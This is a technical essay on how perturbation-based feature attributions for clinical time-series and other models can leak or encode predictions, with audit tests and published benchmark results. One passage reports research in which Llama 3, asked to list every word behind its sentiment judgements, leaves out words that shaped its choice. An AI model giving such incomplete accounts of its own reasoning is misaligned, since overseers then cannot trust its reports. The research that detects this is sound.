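Training may not find a solution that leaks information, even when the objective rewards it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran ExtrMask on this formula, and it did well, with an AUP of 1.00 and an AUR of 0.88, compared with an AUR of 0.67 for Dynamask. The missing 12 percent may largely be readings near zero, whose squares add almost nothing to the output. Either λ2 was high in that run or gradient descent never reached the lower-loss solution. The second is plausible, because the network would have had to learn to compute the square root of a sum of squares and put it in the right place, which is much harder than learning to copy a single reading.

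### What happens when the replacement becomes cheaper

Enguehard varied the two weights on the two-state series. With λ1 = 1, lowering λ2 from 1 to 0.1 reduced recall (AUR) from 0.75 to 0.08, while precision (AUP) rose to 0.95.

Comparing the penalties for copying and keeping a reading predicts these recall figures surprisingly well. The feature that determines the label averages 1.6 in the first state and −1.5 in the second, with a variance of 0.8, so about 28 percent of the truly important readings lie between −1 and 1. At λ2 = 1, those are the readings with a lower penalty for copying than for keeping. If the mask kept all the others in full, its AUR would be 0.72. At λ2 = 0.1, the threshold rises to 10, which is larger than any reading is likely to be, and the predicted AUR is 0. Some of this agreement must be luck, because the calculation assumes that nobody rescaled the series and ignores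 the prediction error and the path that the search takes.

AUR fell when non-zero replacements were penalized less, while λ1, the penalty for keeping a reading, stayed the same. A fall in AUR can mean merely that the mask values shrank, but with λ1 unchanged, the replacement probably began to carry information that the mask had been letting through.

The learned replacement could in principle have carried the information by inferring the hidden readings from their neighbours. But if the printed transition matrix is right, readings at different steps of the two-state series are independent, so the neighbours would help little. The other features at the same step help to identify the state but provide almost no further information about the hidden value. The replacement was more likely to carry the information by copying the hidden value or by writing a new signal based on it. Enguehard doesn't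 report what the replacements contained at λ2 = 0.1, or what the model predicts from them alone, so the evidence from the ablation is strong but circumstantial.

Precision rose as recall fell because leakage removes cells from the mask without adding wrong ones, so the few that remain can be almost all correct. A researcher who chose the weights by AUP would prefer the setting whose mask leaves out most of the important cells. The same problem may explain the recall of 0.01 that Jang and colleagues later found for ExtrMask, although their precision of 0.56 doesn't fit the pattern.

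On MIMIC-III, the settings that leave the least room for leakage gave some of the best scores. With λ1 = 0.01 and λ2 of at least 1, hiding a reading and copying it into the replacement lowers the loss only if the reading is smaller than 0.01. But a low λ1 also lets the mask keep many more readings, which gives the removal test a fuller ranking. Because the experiment changes both things at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from blocking leakage.

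### How the software weighs the penalties

A threshold of λ1/λ2 is useful to an auditor only if the software computes the penalties as the formula suggests. *Attribution Models*, a documentation page for Enguehard's time_interpret library, lists a default of 1 for both weights. It describes λ2 as the "Weighting for the model output loss", which a user could easily mistake for the weight on the prediction error. In the objective, λ2 weights the output of the replacement network.

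The documentation doesn't specify whether the penalties are sums or averages over the cells. This doesn't affect the choice between keeping and hiding a reading, as long as the software treats both penalties alike, because the mask and the replacement have the same number of cells. But it greatly affects a third option, which is to drop the reading, put nothing in its place and accept some prediction error. Averaging over the 1,488 cells of a MIMIC-III record makes the penalty for keeping each cell 1,488 times smaller than summing does.

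The published results imply that some step in the software must reduce the penalties relative to the prediction error. In the two-state series, the best possible predictor gives the label a probability of about 82 percent when all readings are at their first-state averages, and 50 percent when all three readings are zero. Replacing everything at that step therefore raises the cross-entropy by about 0.22. If the penalties were plain sums with λ1 = 1, keeping even one reading would add 1 to the penalty and lower the cross-entropy by at most about 0.22. The best mask would then be almost empty, yet Enguehard obtained a recall of 0.75 with these weights. Readers can't repeat the search from a report that gives λ1 and λ2 without this scaling.

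The replacement network is an optional argument that defaults to None, and the published code of the attribution function, tint, sets the baseline to zero if the user doesn't provide one. A user who accepts all the defaults therefore appears to get a learned mask with a fixed replacement of zero. That replacement can't carry the information it is meant to remove, but this is not the method that the paper recommends, and "ExtrMask with default settings" could refer to either version.

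When the user provides a network, the function trains it together with the mask on the same records that it explains, for up to 100 passes by default. It returns only the mask, so the output doesn't show what the replacement contained. However, a user who builds the mask object before calling the function can still get the trained network from that object and run it on any record to inspect the replacement. This takes a few lines of code, but the user has to know there is a reason to do it.

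### Later readings in place of earlier ones

A learned replacement is meant partly to fill gaps using other readings, as in Enguehard's example of recurring glucose peaks. His reasoning holds when the mask keeps the other peaks, but ExtrMask's network receives every peak, even those the mask drops. The network can restore the first peak from the second and the second from the first, so the mask can drop every peak in the record.

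The same can happen with repeated laboratory values. Suppose one blood test fills hours 10 to 15 with the same lactate value, and the model uses only the value at hour 10. A bidirectional network, which reads the series forwards and backwards, can restore hour 10 from hour 11 or hour 15. Because it reads those hours directly, the mask doesn't have to keep them either. All six cells can then score 0, in which case the importance of hour 10 disappears from the attribution rather than moving to a later hour.

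A possible remedy is to give the network only the kept readings, m·x, instead of the full series x. The mask would then have to keep at least one of the six cells to restore the lactate value, so the attribution would correctly show that some lactate reading mattered. The pattern of kept cells could still convey the prediction, which is a separate problem with learned masks.

Bidirectional networks cause another problem for models that predict at every step. The replacement at hour 9 can depend on a reading from hour 20, so the model's prediction for hour 10 may rest on information that did not yet exist. The tint code has an option that produces a separate attribution for each time step and sets all later readings to zero before the search begins. This keeps readings from after the prediction out of the replacements, but the reading at hour 9 can still leak into the replacement for hour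 5.

In his MIMIC-III ablation, Enguehard compared a bidirectional network with a forward-only one. The forward-only network scored slightly better, and its results varied less between runs. Less leakage from later measurements would explain this, but so would the forward-only network being smaller and easier to train. If both networks produce replacements close to zero, the direction in which they read can't matter much.

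The past-only network can still leak the reading it replaces. A standard recurrent network takes in the reading at step t before it produces its output for step t, so it can pass the value straight through. Shifting the output by one step would prevent this, because the network would then have to forecast each reading from the ones before it. However, it would still have access to earlier readings that the mask hides.

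### Does ContraLSP avoid leakage?

Liu, Zhang and colleagues make the most direct published complaint about leakage in these methods. Their example is a series from one of two classes, both of which have readings well away from zero in the middle. Replacing those readings with zeros or averages distorts the shape of the series. Blurred and learned replacements preserve the shape but stay close to the original readings, so they still contain the evidence for the class.

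For blur, the complaint follows from the arithmetic, since a fully masked reading can retain about 40 percent of the weight in its own replacement. For learned replacements, it seems to conflict with another criticism in the same paper, that ExtrMask's replacements are close to zero, because a replacement close to zero can't also be close to a reading far from zero. But the two criticisms may apply to different settings, since a low λ2 penalizes copying only lightly and a high λ2 pushes all replacements towards zero. A replacement can also be both small and informative, like the value of 0.5 in the lactate example.

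ContraLSP's replacement is also a function of the input. Its contrastive loss is supposed to make the replacement uninformative by moving it towards the other group of series, but if this works perfectly, the replacement carries a great deal of information. For example, if every patient in class 1 gets a replacement value of −2 and every patient in class 0 gets 2, anyone who knows this rule can identify the class from the replacement without error.

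A filler that gives the model evidence for the wrong class would not hide the important readings, because the mask has to keep enough real readings to outweigh that evidence. Class information in a filler is harmful only when it leads the model to its original prediction. Evidence against that prediction is more likely to make the mask keep too many readings. For an auditor who wants to establish that a model did not use an input, keeping too many readings is safer than leaving out important ones.

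But ContraLSP, as published, doesn't guarantee that the replacement values will oppose the original prediction. It forms its groups without class labels, so the "other group" may not be the other class. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also describe training the replacement function on the error in the perturbed prediction, which pushes the function to preserve the prediction, as in ExtrMask.

That leaves a penalty on the size of the replacement, which again has to be compared with the penalty for opening the gate. With a noise level of 0.5, opening a gate fully adds 0.98·α to the loss, and hiding the reading adds β·|r|. For α = 1, hiding therefore gives the lower loss when |r| is below 0.49 if β = 2, and below 9.8 if β = 0.1. This fits the collapse in ContraLSP's recall on the switch-feature series when β drops from 2 to 0.1, which is similar to the collapse in ExtrMask's recall. β also weights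 the contrastive loss, but removing that loss hardly changed the results. If that ablation left the size penalty in place, the size penalty normally prevents the collapse. But ContraLSP's precision also fell, whereas ExtrMask's rose, so leakage may not be the only problem.

### Is the penalty enough?

A defender of ExtrMask can reply that leakage is a known risk, and that λ2 is meant to control it and does so at sensible settings. The best evidence for this is that most of the replacements Bant and colleagues plotted resembled a constant zero, which carries no information about a particular patient.

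Enguehard's comparison with zero replacements also supports the defence. Removing the cells ranked highest by masks trained with learned replacements changed slightly more predictions than removing those ranked highest by masks trained with zeros, which can't leak. If leakage had kept many decisive readings out of the top of the ranking, removing the top-ranked cells should have changed fewer predictions. Widespread leakage is therefore unlikely at the settings he used on MIMIC-III.

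Fan and colleagues found no perturbed series in their artificial dataset that was unlike the training data, but this result has no bearing on leakage. If the network copies every reading, the perturbed series is identical to the original and passes any test of realism.

The defence is weaker for individual cells. A leak can be a single value of 0.5 among 1,488, in the cell an auditor is asking about. A reader could easily miss it in a plot that otherwise shows zeros, and it would make little difference to a score averaged over thousands of patients.

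We can put a limit on the damage. Let K be the largest amount by which the model's output can change per unit change in any one reading. Hiding n readings pays only if the replacement values add up to less than n·λ1/λ2, so together they can move the output by at most

K·n·λ1/λ2

If K is 0.2 and the weights λ1 and λ2 are equal, hiding one reading can account for up to 20 percentage points of risk. With λ1/λ2 = 0.01, the limit is 0.2 points for one reading but 20 points for 100 readings. The auditor also has to know K, and neural networks can respond very steeply to unusual inputs. The formula is more useful for showing that equal weights are risky than for certifying any particular setting.

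If the penalty weight λ2 is low enough for the replacement to vary between patients, the replacement can also depend on the readings the mask hides. Raising λ2 enough to force every value to zero prevents this, but it also removes the reason for learning the replacement. Restricting the network's input to the kept readings would address the cause.

### How to test a replacement for leakage

The simplest test is to run the model on the replacement alone, with no real readings. A useful summary is the share of the model's response that comes back:

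recovered share = [f_c(NN(x)) − f_c(0)] / [f_c(x) − f_c(0)]

Here f_c(0) is the model's score for a record of zeros. If the predicted risk is 70 percent for the real record, 10 percent for zeros and 60 percent for the replacement, the recovered share is 50/60, or 83 percent. The model then produces most of the prediction without any real readings, so the mask can't be a complete account of what the model used.

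The comparison with zeros is essential because a replacement can reproduce most predictions without leaking any information. If a model predicts survival for 94 percent of patients and also for a record of zeros, replacing every record with zeros reproduces 94 percent of the predictions. The test is therefore informative mainly for patients the model predicts will die, since their predictions differ from the one for zeros.

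A leak can pass this test if it works only in combination with a kept reading. Suppose an alarm requires both high lactate and low blood pressure. The mask keeps the blood pressure, and the replacement leaks the lactate. The replacement alone doesn't trigger the alarm, because the blood pressure is missing. To find this leak, the auditor can leave the patient's mask and kept readings in place and take the filler from another patient, x′:

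m·x + (1 − m)·NN(x′)

If the alarm stops when the filler comes from a patient x′ with normal lactate, the original filler was contributing to the alarm. A borrowed filler might also change the model's output merely because it doesn't match the kept readings. The auditor can check for this by also borrowing fillers from other patients with alarms. A mismatch should have a similar effect whichever group the filler comes from, while a leak should matter mostly when the two patients' predictions differ.

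An auditor can also train a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the replacement alone. The label should be the model's prediction, not the patient's actual outcome, because the attribution explains the model. The auditor tests the probe on patients it wasn't trained on, using a measure that a constant guess can't inflate, such as the area under the ROC curve. A probe can detect information anywhere in the replacement, including patterns nobody thought to look for.

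Its success needs careful interpretation. A probe would recover the label perfectly from ContraLSP's opposing fillers in the example above, although they hide nothing. It would also succeed if the network had inferred the label from readings that the mask keeps, which is legitimate. The stricter question is whether the replacement reveals more about the hidden readings than the kept ones already do. In the notation of information theory, a replacement without leakage satisfies

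I(x_hidden; r | m, m·x) = 0

which means that once we know the mask and the kept readings, the replacement r tells us nothing more about the readings it hides. An auditor can approximate this with two probes that both try to predict the hidden readings, one from the kept readings and the mask, the other from these plus the replacement. If the second does clearly better on new patients, the replacement has leaked. If it does no better, the probe may simply have been too weak to find the leak, especially when few patients have the prediction in question.

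As a final check, the auditor can repeat the search with a replacement that doesn't depend on the input, such as each feature's average, and compare the two masks cell by cell. Enguehard made this comparison for overall scores, but an auditor should look for individual cells that score high with the input-independent replacement and near zero with the learned one. Some cells will differ by chance, because a search can keep either of two duplicate readings, so the auditor needs several runs of each version to estimate how many. Each suspicious cell then needs a direct test. In the lactate example, setting only the reading at hour 30 to zero turns the alarm off, which shows that the model used that reading.

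A blind replacement, one that never receives the patient's series, is a sound control only if nobody has fitted it to that patient. If the auditor explains a single record and trains a constant as the replacement, gradient descent can still adjust the constant until the model returns that patient's prediction, because the training objective includes that prediction. The mask can then fall to zero, just as it would if the replacement had copied the patient's reading. The auditor should therefore set the control's values from other patients' data before the search and keep them fixed throughout.

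## Can the choice of inputs give the answer away?

A mask can reveal a prediction even when the replacement is a constant. Suppose a mask keeps the heart rate at hour 1 for every patient the model expects to die, and the heart rate at hour 2 for everyone else. Even if neither reading affects the prediction, anyone who knows the rule can recover the prediction from which hour was kept. This is called encoding, where an explanation conveys the prediction through its choice of inputs rather than their values.

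Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, traced the problem to methods that train two neural networks together. The selector receives the whole input x and returns a mask s of zeros and ones. The predictor receives only the masked input and predicts the label y. Training adjusts both networks to maximise the average of

log q(y | masked x) − λ·R(s)

where q is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label and R(s) grows with the number of kept inputs. INVASE, one of these methods, charges a price per input in this way, while L2X keeps a fixed number, k. Once trained, the selector can explain a new example in a single run, so these methods are much faster than a separate search for each patient. But nothing in the objective requires the predictor to use the values of the inputs it receives.

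### Two lemmas

The first lemma in the paper covers labels that the inputs fully determine. If there are no more classes than inputs, and the penalty R rises with every input kept, the best solution keeps at most one input per example. To prove this, Jethani and colleagues have the selector classify each example. It assigns each class a different input and keeps only the one assigned to the example's class. The predictor learns which position stands for which class, so it makes no errors, and keeping more inputs would only increase the penalty.

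For a mortality record with 1,488 cells, a mask could reveal the outcome by keeping one particular cell for deaths and none for survivors. Real outcomes are uncertain, but each mask can instead stand for a set of class probabilities. There are 1,489 masks that keep at most one cell, enough to convey any risk of death to within 0.04 percentage points.

The second lemma concerns control-flow features, which are inputs that only determine which other inputs count. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. A cardiac scan helps to predict mortality if troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more useful if troponin is normal. A selector can use the troponin value to choose the relevant image, then keep only that image. The predictor can infer which rule applies from the image it receives, so it predicts just as well without troponin,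 and the smaller mask has a lower penalty. The best solution therefore omits troponin, although troponin affects every patient's prediction.

Jethani and colleagues tested this on artificial data with eleven independent inputs, where the sign of the eleventh decides which of two formulas generates the label. A correct explanation always includes the eleventh input. L2X included it in 24 to 62 percent of cases, depending on the formulas, and INVASE in 38 to 47 percent. The lemma predicts zero. They attribute the difference to incomplete training and, for L2X, to values of k that let it select an extra input.

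### Training an evaluator on random masks

To detect encoding, Jethani and colleagues train a separate network, EVAL-X. For each training example, they hide each input with probability one half, independently of its value, and train the network to predict the label from the rest. These masks carry no information about the label, so the network can learn only from the values of the visible inputs. With enough data and capacity, it learns the probability of the label given any subset of inputs. They then run EVAL-X on the explainer's masks.

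REAL-X, their own explanation method, applies the same idea during training. Its predictor learns only from random masks, and its selector has to find small masks that work with that predictor. They compared the methods on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
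| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

A network that received all the pixels reached 97.8 percent accuracy. L2X came close with one pixel, but EVAL-X, given the same pixel, was about as accurate as random guessing among ten digits.

The random masks used to train EVAL-X keep about 392 of the 784 pixels and practically never just one. EVAL-X was therefore not trained on images as empty as L2X's, and this alone could lower its accuracy on them. This gap in training doesn't vindicate L2X, since the value of one pixel can't identify a digit with 96 percent accuracy, but it could distort closer comparisons.

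REAL-X also lost 7 points, even though its predictor and EVAL-X learned from the same kind of random masks. The selector may have found masks that suit the errors of its own predictor. That could happen with any fixed predictor, including a model under audit.

The same pattern appeared on chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. The L2X and INVASE predictors were at least 73 percent accurate, but EVAL-X was only 54 percent accurate on L2X's masks and 52 percent on INVASE's. Two radiologists ranked four methods by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis, and REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08. Their ranking is evidence that the selections are plausible, but the EVAL-X scores are more direct evidence about encoding.

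An older evaluation method, ROAR, misses this fault. Hooker and colleagues proposed it in 2019 because a model may respond oddly to masked inputs unlike those in its training data. ROAR trains a new model on inputs that the explainer has masked, then tests it on other inputs masked the same way. But if the explainer always keeps one pixel for a 3 and another for an 8, the new model can learn that code just as the original predictor did. Its high accuracy then seems to confirm that the selected pixels were informative.

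### A definition that covers any explanation

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define the problem without reference to how the explanation was made. Let S be the set of inputs that a mask keeps and x_S their values. The explanation is encoding if, for some explanations that occur with positive probability,

P(y | x_S, the mask kept exactly S) ≠ P(y | x_S)

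A mask encodes the label when knowing which inputs the method chose adds information about the label beyond what the values of those inputs provide. This can't happen if the mask is the same for every example. A mask that varies between examples is also safe if it includes all the informative inputs that determined the selection.

Puli and colleagues illustrate the definition with three independent inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If x₃ = 1, the label equals x₁ with probability 0.9, and if x₃ = 0, it equals x₂ with probability 0.9. A mask keeps x₁ when x₃ = 1 and x₂ when x₃ = 0. Suppose it keeps x₁ and the value is 1. Based on that value alone, the label is 1 with probability 0.7, because half of the time the label depends on x₂ instead. Knowing that the mask kept x₁ reveals that x₃ = 1 and raises the probability to 0.9.

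EVAL-X can only partly detect this encoding. The table below applies the paper's formulas to the example. The EVAL-X column gives the average log-probability of the label given the kept values, so scores closer to zero are better.

| Inputs kept | EVAL-X score | Added information, φ | STRIPE-X score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ and the input it points to | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Only the input that x₃ points to | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
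| Always x₁ | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always x₃ | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

The best explanation is an honest one, and Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. If a report may name only one input, however, the encoding mask in the second row beats both honest ones. They therefore propose STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α·φ

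Here φ is the average mutual information between the label and the fact that the mask kept S, given the values in S. With α large enough, every encoding explanation scores below every non-encoding one. A non-encoding explanation can't score below −H(y), so any lower score indicates encoding. −H(y) is the score for predicting from class frequencies alone, which is −0.69 when two classes are equally common. However, trained networks must estimate both terms of the score, and with α = 20, the value used in all of the paper's experiments, a small error in φ can make a non-encoding explanation look like an encoding one.

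REAL-X also fails in the way the second row shows. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one input, it produced this kind of encoding on at least 80 percent of simulated examples, and on every image in a task where a colour determined which of two animal pictures supplied the label. Training the predictor on random masks prevents the two networks from developing a shared arbitrary code, but the selector can still use x₃ to choose an input without showing x₃ itself.

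By this definition, even the answer key of the two-state series counts as encoding, because it marks feature 2 only in the first state. If the printed transition matrix is correct, the probability of label 1 is about 57 percent when we know only that feature 2 is 1.6, and 83 percent when we also know that the key marked feature 2. An attribution can therefore get a perfect score on this benchmark without showing how the model might have inferred the state.

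### Explanations written by a language model

Puli and colleagues also tested explanations that the large language model Llama 3 wrote for its own judgements of short reviews of films. Each review used one adjective for the reviewer's day and another for the film. A second sentence either left the adjectives as they were or told the reader to swap them. The researchers prompted the model to judge the sentiment and list all the words it had based its judgement on.

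In more than 70 percent of cases, Llama 3 listed the adjective that described the film but left out the second sentence. For one review it listed "hollow", but when the second sentence called for a swap, it listed "resplendent" instead, so the second sentence must have influenced the selection. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, well below the threshold of −0.69. The experiment shows that instructing a model to list everything it used is not enough to prevent encoding. It doesn't show how often encoding occurs in ordinary text, because the reviews followed two templates and the score covered only the five most common selections.

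For an audit, y should be the model's prediction rather than the patient's outcome. Puli and colleagues point out that their definition of encoding can describe either the data or a model, depending on where the labels come from. An auditor who uses real outcomes to test for encoding would partly be testing whether the hospital's model is accurate.

### Evidence for one class only

An explanation can also mislead without any code, by leaving out the evidence against a prediction. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, study methods that produce a separate attribution for each class, including LIME, SHAP (a widely used method based on Shapley values) and integrated gradients. These methods can mislead in this way even when they explain a fixed model. If the attribution is for the true label, the top-ranked inputs can predict that label better on average than the full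 input does, because the method used the label to choose them. Using the predicted class instead removes this advantage on average, but for individual patients the selected inputs can still make the predicted class look more likely than the full record does.

One example is a discharge note that says a patient denies chest pain. The patient's chance of readmission may be 55 percent, but removing the word "denies" might make it appear to be 80 percent.

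The objective in Fong and Vedaldi's original preservation game has this bias. Suppose a model gives a patient a 52 percent risk of death, and hiding a reassuring blood pressure raises the risk to 80 percent. The objective increases with the score for the class under study, so hiding the reading improves it by 0.28 and also makes the mask smaller. Later versions compare the predictions with and without the mask, so the rise counts as an error. If the error is measured by cross-entropy, hiding the reading raises the loss from 0.69 to 0.89, and the mask keeps the blood pressure unless the size penalty for keeping it exceeds 0.20.

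This protects only the complete mask that the search returns. Reporting just the top-ranked part may reintroduce the bias. That could be why the model's confidence rose when Enguehard kept only ExtrMask's top-ranked cells.

Jethani and colleagues recommend methods that try to preserve the whole distribution of predictions. Their SHAP-KL gives each subset of inputs the value

v(S) = −KL(p(y | x) ‖ p(y | x_S))

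and computes Shapley values from it. An input earns credit for bringing the prediction closer to the one for the full record, whether it raises or lowers the risk. In theory the best ranking is of this kind, but the experiments were less clear. They scored each ranking by how well its top inputs predicted the label, averaged over all sizes of subset. A distribution-based method scored best on electrocardiograms (−0.068 against −0.069 for the best class-based method) and on retinal images (−1.400 against −1.443). On hospital discharge notes, LIME scored −0.614 and SHAP-KL −0.618.

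Jethani and colleagues see a use for class-based methods when the class is the same for every example. An auditor can use one to find what raises the predicted risk of death across all patients, provided the report describes the result as evidence for that class and not as a summary of the record.

### Selecting inputs without looking at the rest

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) sets a stricter standard. A selector is free of leakage only if the probability of each mask depends on the values that the mask keeps, and not on the hidden inputs or the label. The paper's example has two independent inputs, each 0 or 1, and a label equal to their sum.

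| Inputs | What the mask keeps | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | first input, value 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | second input, value 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | second input, value 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | nothing | 0 |

The mask keeps 0.75 inputs on average, but each entry in the middle column occurs only once, so the entry is enough to identify both inputs and the label.

To test existing methods, Oosterhuis and colleagues built a problem with ten such inputs in five pairs. The label is the square of the number of pairs in which both inputs are 1. Because they knew all 1,024 possible combinations of input values, they could closely approximate the lowest error any method could reach without leakage for a given average number of kept inputs. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet (a single network that both selects and predicts) all had errors below this limit, so they must have leaked. TabNet predicted every label correctly from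 two inputs.

Sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR) starts with every input hidden. At each step, a network receives only the values revealed so far and either stops or reveals more. It can't hide a value again. If an input stays hidden, its value never influenced any choice, so the mask can't reveal that value.

On the earlier benchmark with eleven inputs, SUWR always selected the input that determines which formula applies. It also found about 97 percent or more of the relevant inputs, but in one setting a fifth of the inputs it selected were irrelevant.

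The drawback of SUWR is that it has to choose the first input before it has any information about the patient, so the choice must be the same for everyone or drawn at random from the same distribution. Oosterhuis and colleagues show that this is unavoidable when an explanation may name only one input and all combinations of values can occur. A report that names the single most important reading for each patient will therefore leak unless that choice uses no information about the patient.

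SUWR also trains its own predictor, and the guarantee applies to that predictor. An auditor could train it to imitate a hospital's existing model, but the explanation would describe the imitation. Running the hospital's model on partly revealed records would require replacement values for the hidden entries, because most models can't accept missing values.

### Filling the gaps at random

A predictor trained jointly with the selector can easily learn a code when every hidden input has the same value, such as zero. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) studies this for switch features, which matter only through the range they fall in. In one example, a café's profit depends on different drinks in warm and cold weather. The selector can hide the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that a zero in that position means warm. The predictions stay the same with fewer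 inputs shown, so hiding the temperature on warm days scores better on the training objective than always showing it.

They prove that a solution of this kind can hide the switch feature at least as often as the feature falls in its more common range, which is half the time when the two ranges are equally common. In their experiments, INVASE identified the switch feature in about 51 percent of cases and L2X in about 58 percent, both close to half.

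Hide&Seek trains its selector and predictor together, but its fractional mask mixes each feature's reading with a random draw from that feature's values in the data. No fixed value therefore signals to the predictor that a feature is masked. The penalty on the mask rises with the square of the number of training rounds, so the networks learn to predict before the penalty pushes them to use less of the input. Hide&Seek identified the switch feature in a median of 100 percent of cases. When the features were correlated, with coefficients up to 0.9, the average stayed above 99.4 percent.

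The theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results. Ellinson and colleagues claim that leakage is impossible if the mask contains only zeros and ones and the replacement values are drawn conditional on the kept values. Hide&Seek meets neither condition. The proof also treats the set of kept inputs as fixed, although the selector chooses it from the data. Suppose a single input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the selector keeps it only when it is 1. A random draw replaces every 0, and half of these draws are 1, so the predictor receives a 1 in 75 percent of cases instead of 50 percent. Whenever it receives a 0, the original was 0. Random filling makes a code noisier and harder to learn, but doesn't rule it out.

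Ellinson and colleagues also list REAL-X as a method that avoids leakage. It identified the switch feature every time in their tests, where it could keep as many inputs as it needed. The 2024 results show that this doesn't hold when the explanation may name only one input.

Identifying the switch also does not guarantee that the rest of the selection is correct. Hide&Seek was tested on real credit-card records with labels generated from known formulas. In the three settings with a switch feature, 28 to 39 percent of the features it selected were irrelevant.

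### When the model is frozen

Most of the time-series masks considered so far explain a model whose weights don't change. That model can't learn, for example, that a heart rate kept at hour 1 stands for death. Liu and colleagues, who call encoding the "signaling issue", give this as the reason for the label-consistency term in TimeX++. They let the original classifier judge the perturbed series, as they note ExtrMask already does. TimeX retrains a copy of the classifier, and that copy could learn a code of this kind.

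The protection is incomplete in TimeX++ because the conditioner is also a trained network. It could learn which class a mask indicates and generate a series that the classifier assigns to that class, and only the distance term discourages this.

Dynamask has no trained component of this kind. It fits each mask in a separate search, so no network can learn a code shared between patients, and the construction behind the first lemma does not apply.

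The choice of replacement value can still hide control-flow features. Suppose a model uses a cardiac scan when troponin is above 0.4 on a standardised scale and a chest X-ray otherwise, and the analyst replaces hidden values with the average, 0. If a patient's troponin is 2, hiding it makes the model switch to the X-ray, so the mask has to keep troponin. If it is −0.5, the model uses the X-ray either way, so the mask can drop troponin. Across many patients, troponin would appear to matter only when it is abnormal. An auditor can check for this by replacing troponin with values from many other patients. If a third of those values are above 0.4, about a third of the replacements will make the model switch to the cardiac scan for the patient at −0.5.

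A search can also exploit patterns that the frozen model responds to. Suppose a model predicts death after a sharp fall in any vital sign, and a patient's blood pressure has fallen while the heart rate has stayed at 120. If the replacement value for heart rate is 80, a mask can hide the blood pressure, keep the early heart rates and replace the later ones. The model then receives a sharp fall in heart rate and still predicts death, but the attribution points to heart-rate readings that did not affect the original prediction. Whether the search selects this mask depends on how many cells the search has to keep, and a penalty on changes between neighbouring mask values makes that selection less likely. Dynamask's local average would not create this fall, because the average of a steady heart rate of 120 is 120.

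A model that has learned to use missing values as evidence has to be handled separately. If doctors order lactate tests mainly for patients they are worried about, a missing result may lower the predicted risk. Marking a reading as missing then gives the model new information, even though its weights are frozen.

The choice of inputs can also reveal the prediction during evaluation. A mask fitted to one patient depends on the patient's whole record, so its shape may reveal the prediction even if the frozen model could never have used that shape. Training a new network on the masked records, as ROAR does, lets that network learn from the shapes. Training a classifier on the masks without the readings shows how much the masks reveal. If that classifier is highly accurate, the retrained network's accuracy can't count as evidence that the selected readings were informative. The attributions may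 still be right, because faithful masks may also differ between patients who die and patients who survive.

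## Does a perturbed input reveal how the model treats real ones?

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a heartbeat classifier uses the T wave, the low hump that follows the sharp deflection of each beat. The auditor sets that part of a trace to zero, and the predicted class changes. The classifier may have been using the T wave, or it may have responded to the replacement itself. The flat segment begins and ends with a sudden step, which no heart produces, and a classifier that detects beats by their steep edges might count the steps as extra beats. The prediction could then change even if the T wave didn't matter.

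Training shapes a network's output for inputs that resemble the training data and leaves it largely to chance for those that don't, which are called out-of-distribution. In this example, the auditor can check for this problem by replacing the stretch with a straight line between its two ends, which removes the hump without adding steps. If the prediction now stays the same, the steps probably caused the earlier change.

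*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) argues that when a model gets worse after losing inputs, we can't tell whether the lost information or the unfamiliar input is responsible. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) finds this argument too weak. The paper says that for one trained model, the cause is clear because someone replaced some features and the prediction changed, and that a model familiar with the altered input would be a different model.

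Their own objection is that people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from data, but on unfamiliar inputs the output also depends on the random starting weights and the training settings. Their example is a network that learns to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking any word gives the network the same input, a special token that never occurred in training. Suppose two training runs produce models that both rate "wonderful" as 90 percent likely to be positive, but one rates the mask token at 50 percent and the other at 85. The word's attribution is then 40 points in one model and 5 in the other, even if the models agree on every real word.

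### Two sensors, one of them unused

One response is to make the replacement plausible. Conditional replacement does this by replacing the hidden readings with values that occur alongside the kept ones in real records. FIT's generator does a version of this, and ContraLSP and TimeX++ also aim for in-distribution inputs. Interventional replacement instead sets the hidden readings to values drawn from the data without regard to the kept ones, so the resulting input may be implausible.

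*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example that shows how much the choice matters. Two sensors, A and B, always agree and read 0 or 1 equally often. The model outputs A's reading and ignores B. Both currently read 1.

| Readings kept | Average output, conditional | Average output, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
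| A only | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only when the analyst keeps only B. Conditional replacement then sets A to 1, because A is always 1 when B is 1. Interventional replacement sets A to 0 half the time.

With conditional replacement, sensors A and B each add 0.5 when the analyst restores them first and nothing when they come second, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25. With interventional replacement, A's Shapley value is 0.5 and B's is 0.

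Conditional replacement can credit B even when the sensors' readings are imperfectly correlated. If both readings are standardised and normally distributed with correlation ρ, B gets a Shapley value of ρ·x_B/2 and A gets the remainder, x_A − ρ·x_B/2. With both readings at 2 and a correlation of 0.9, B gets 0.9 and A gets 1.1, although the model doesn't use B.

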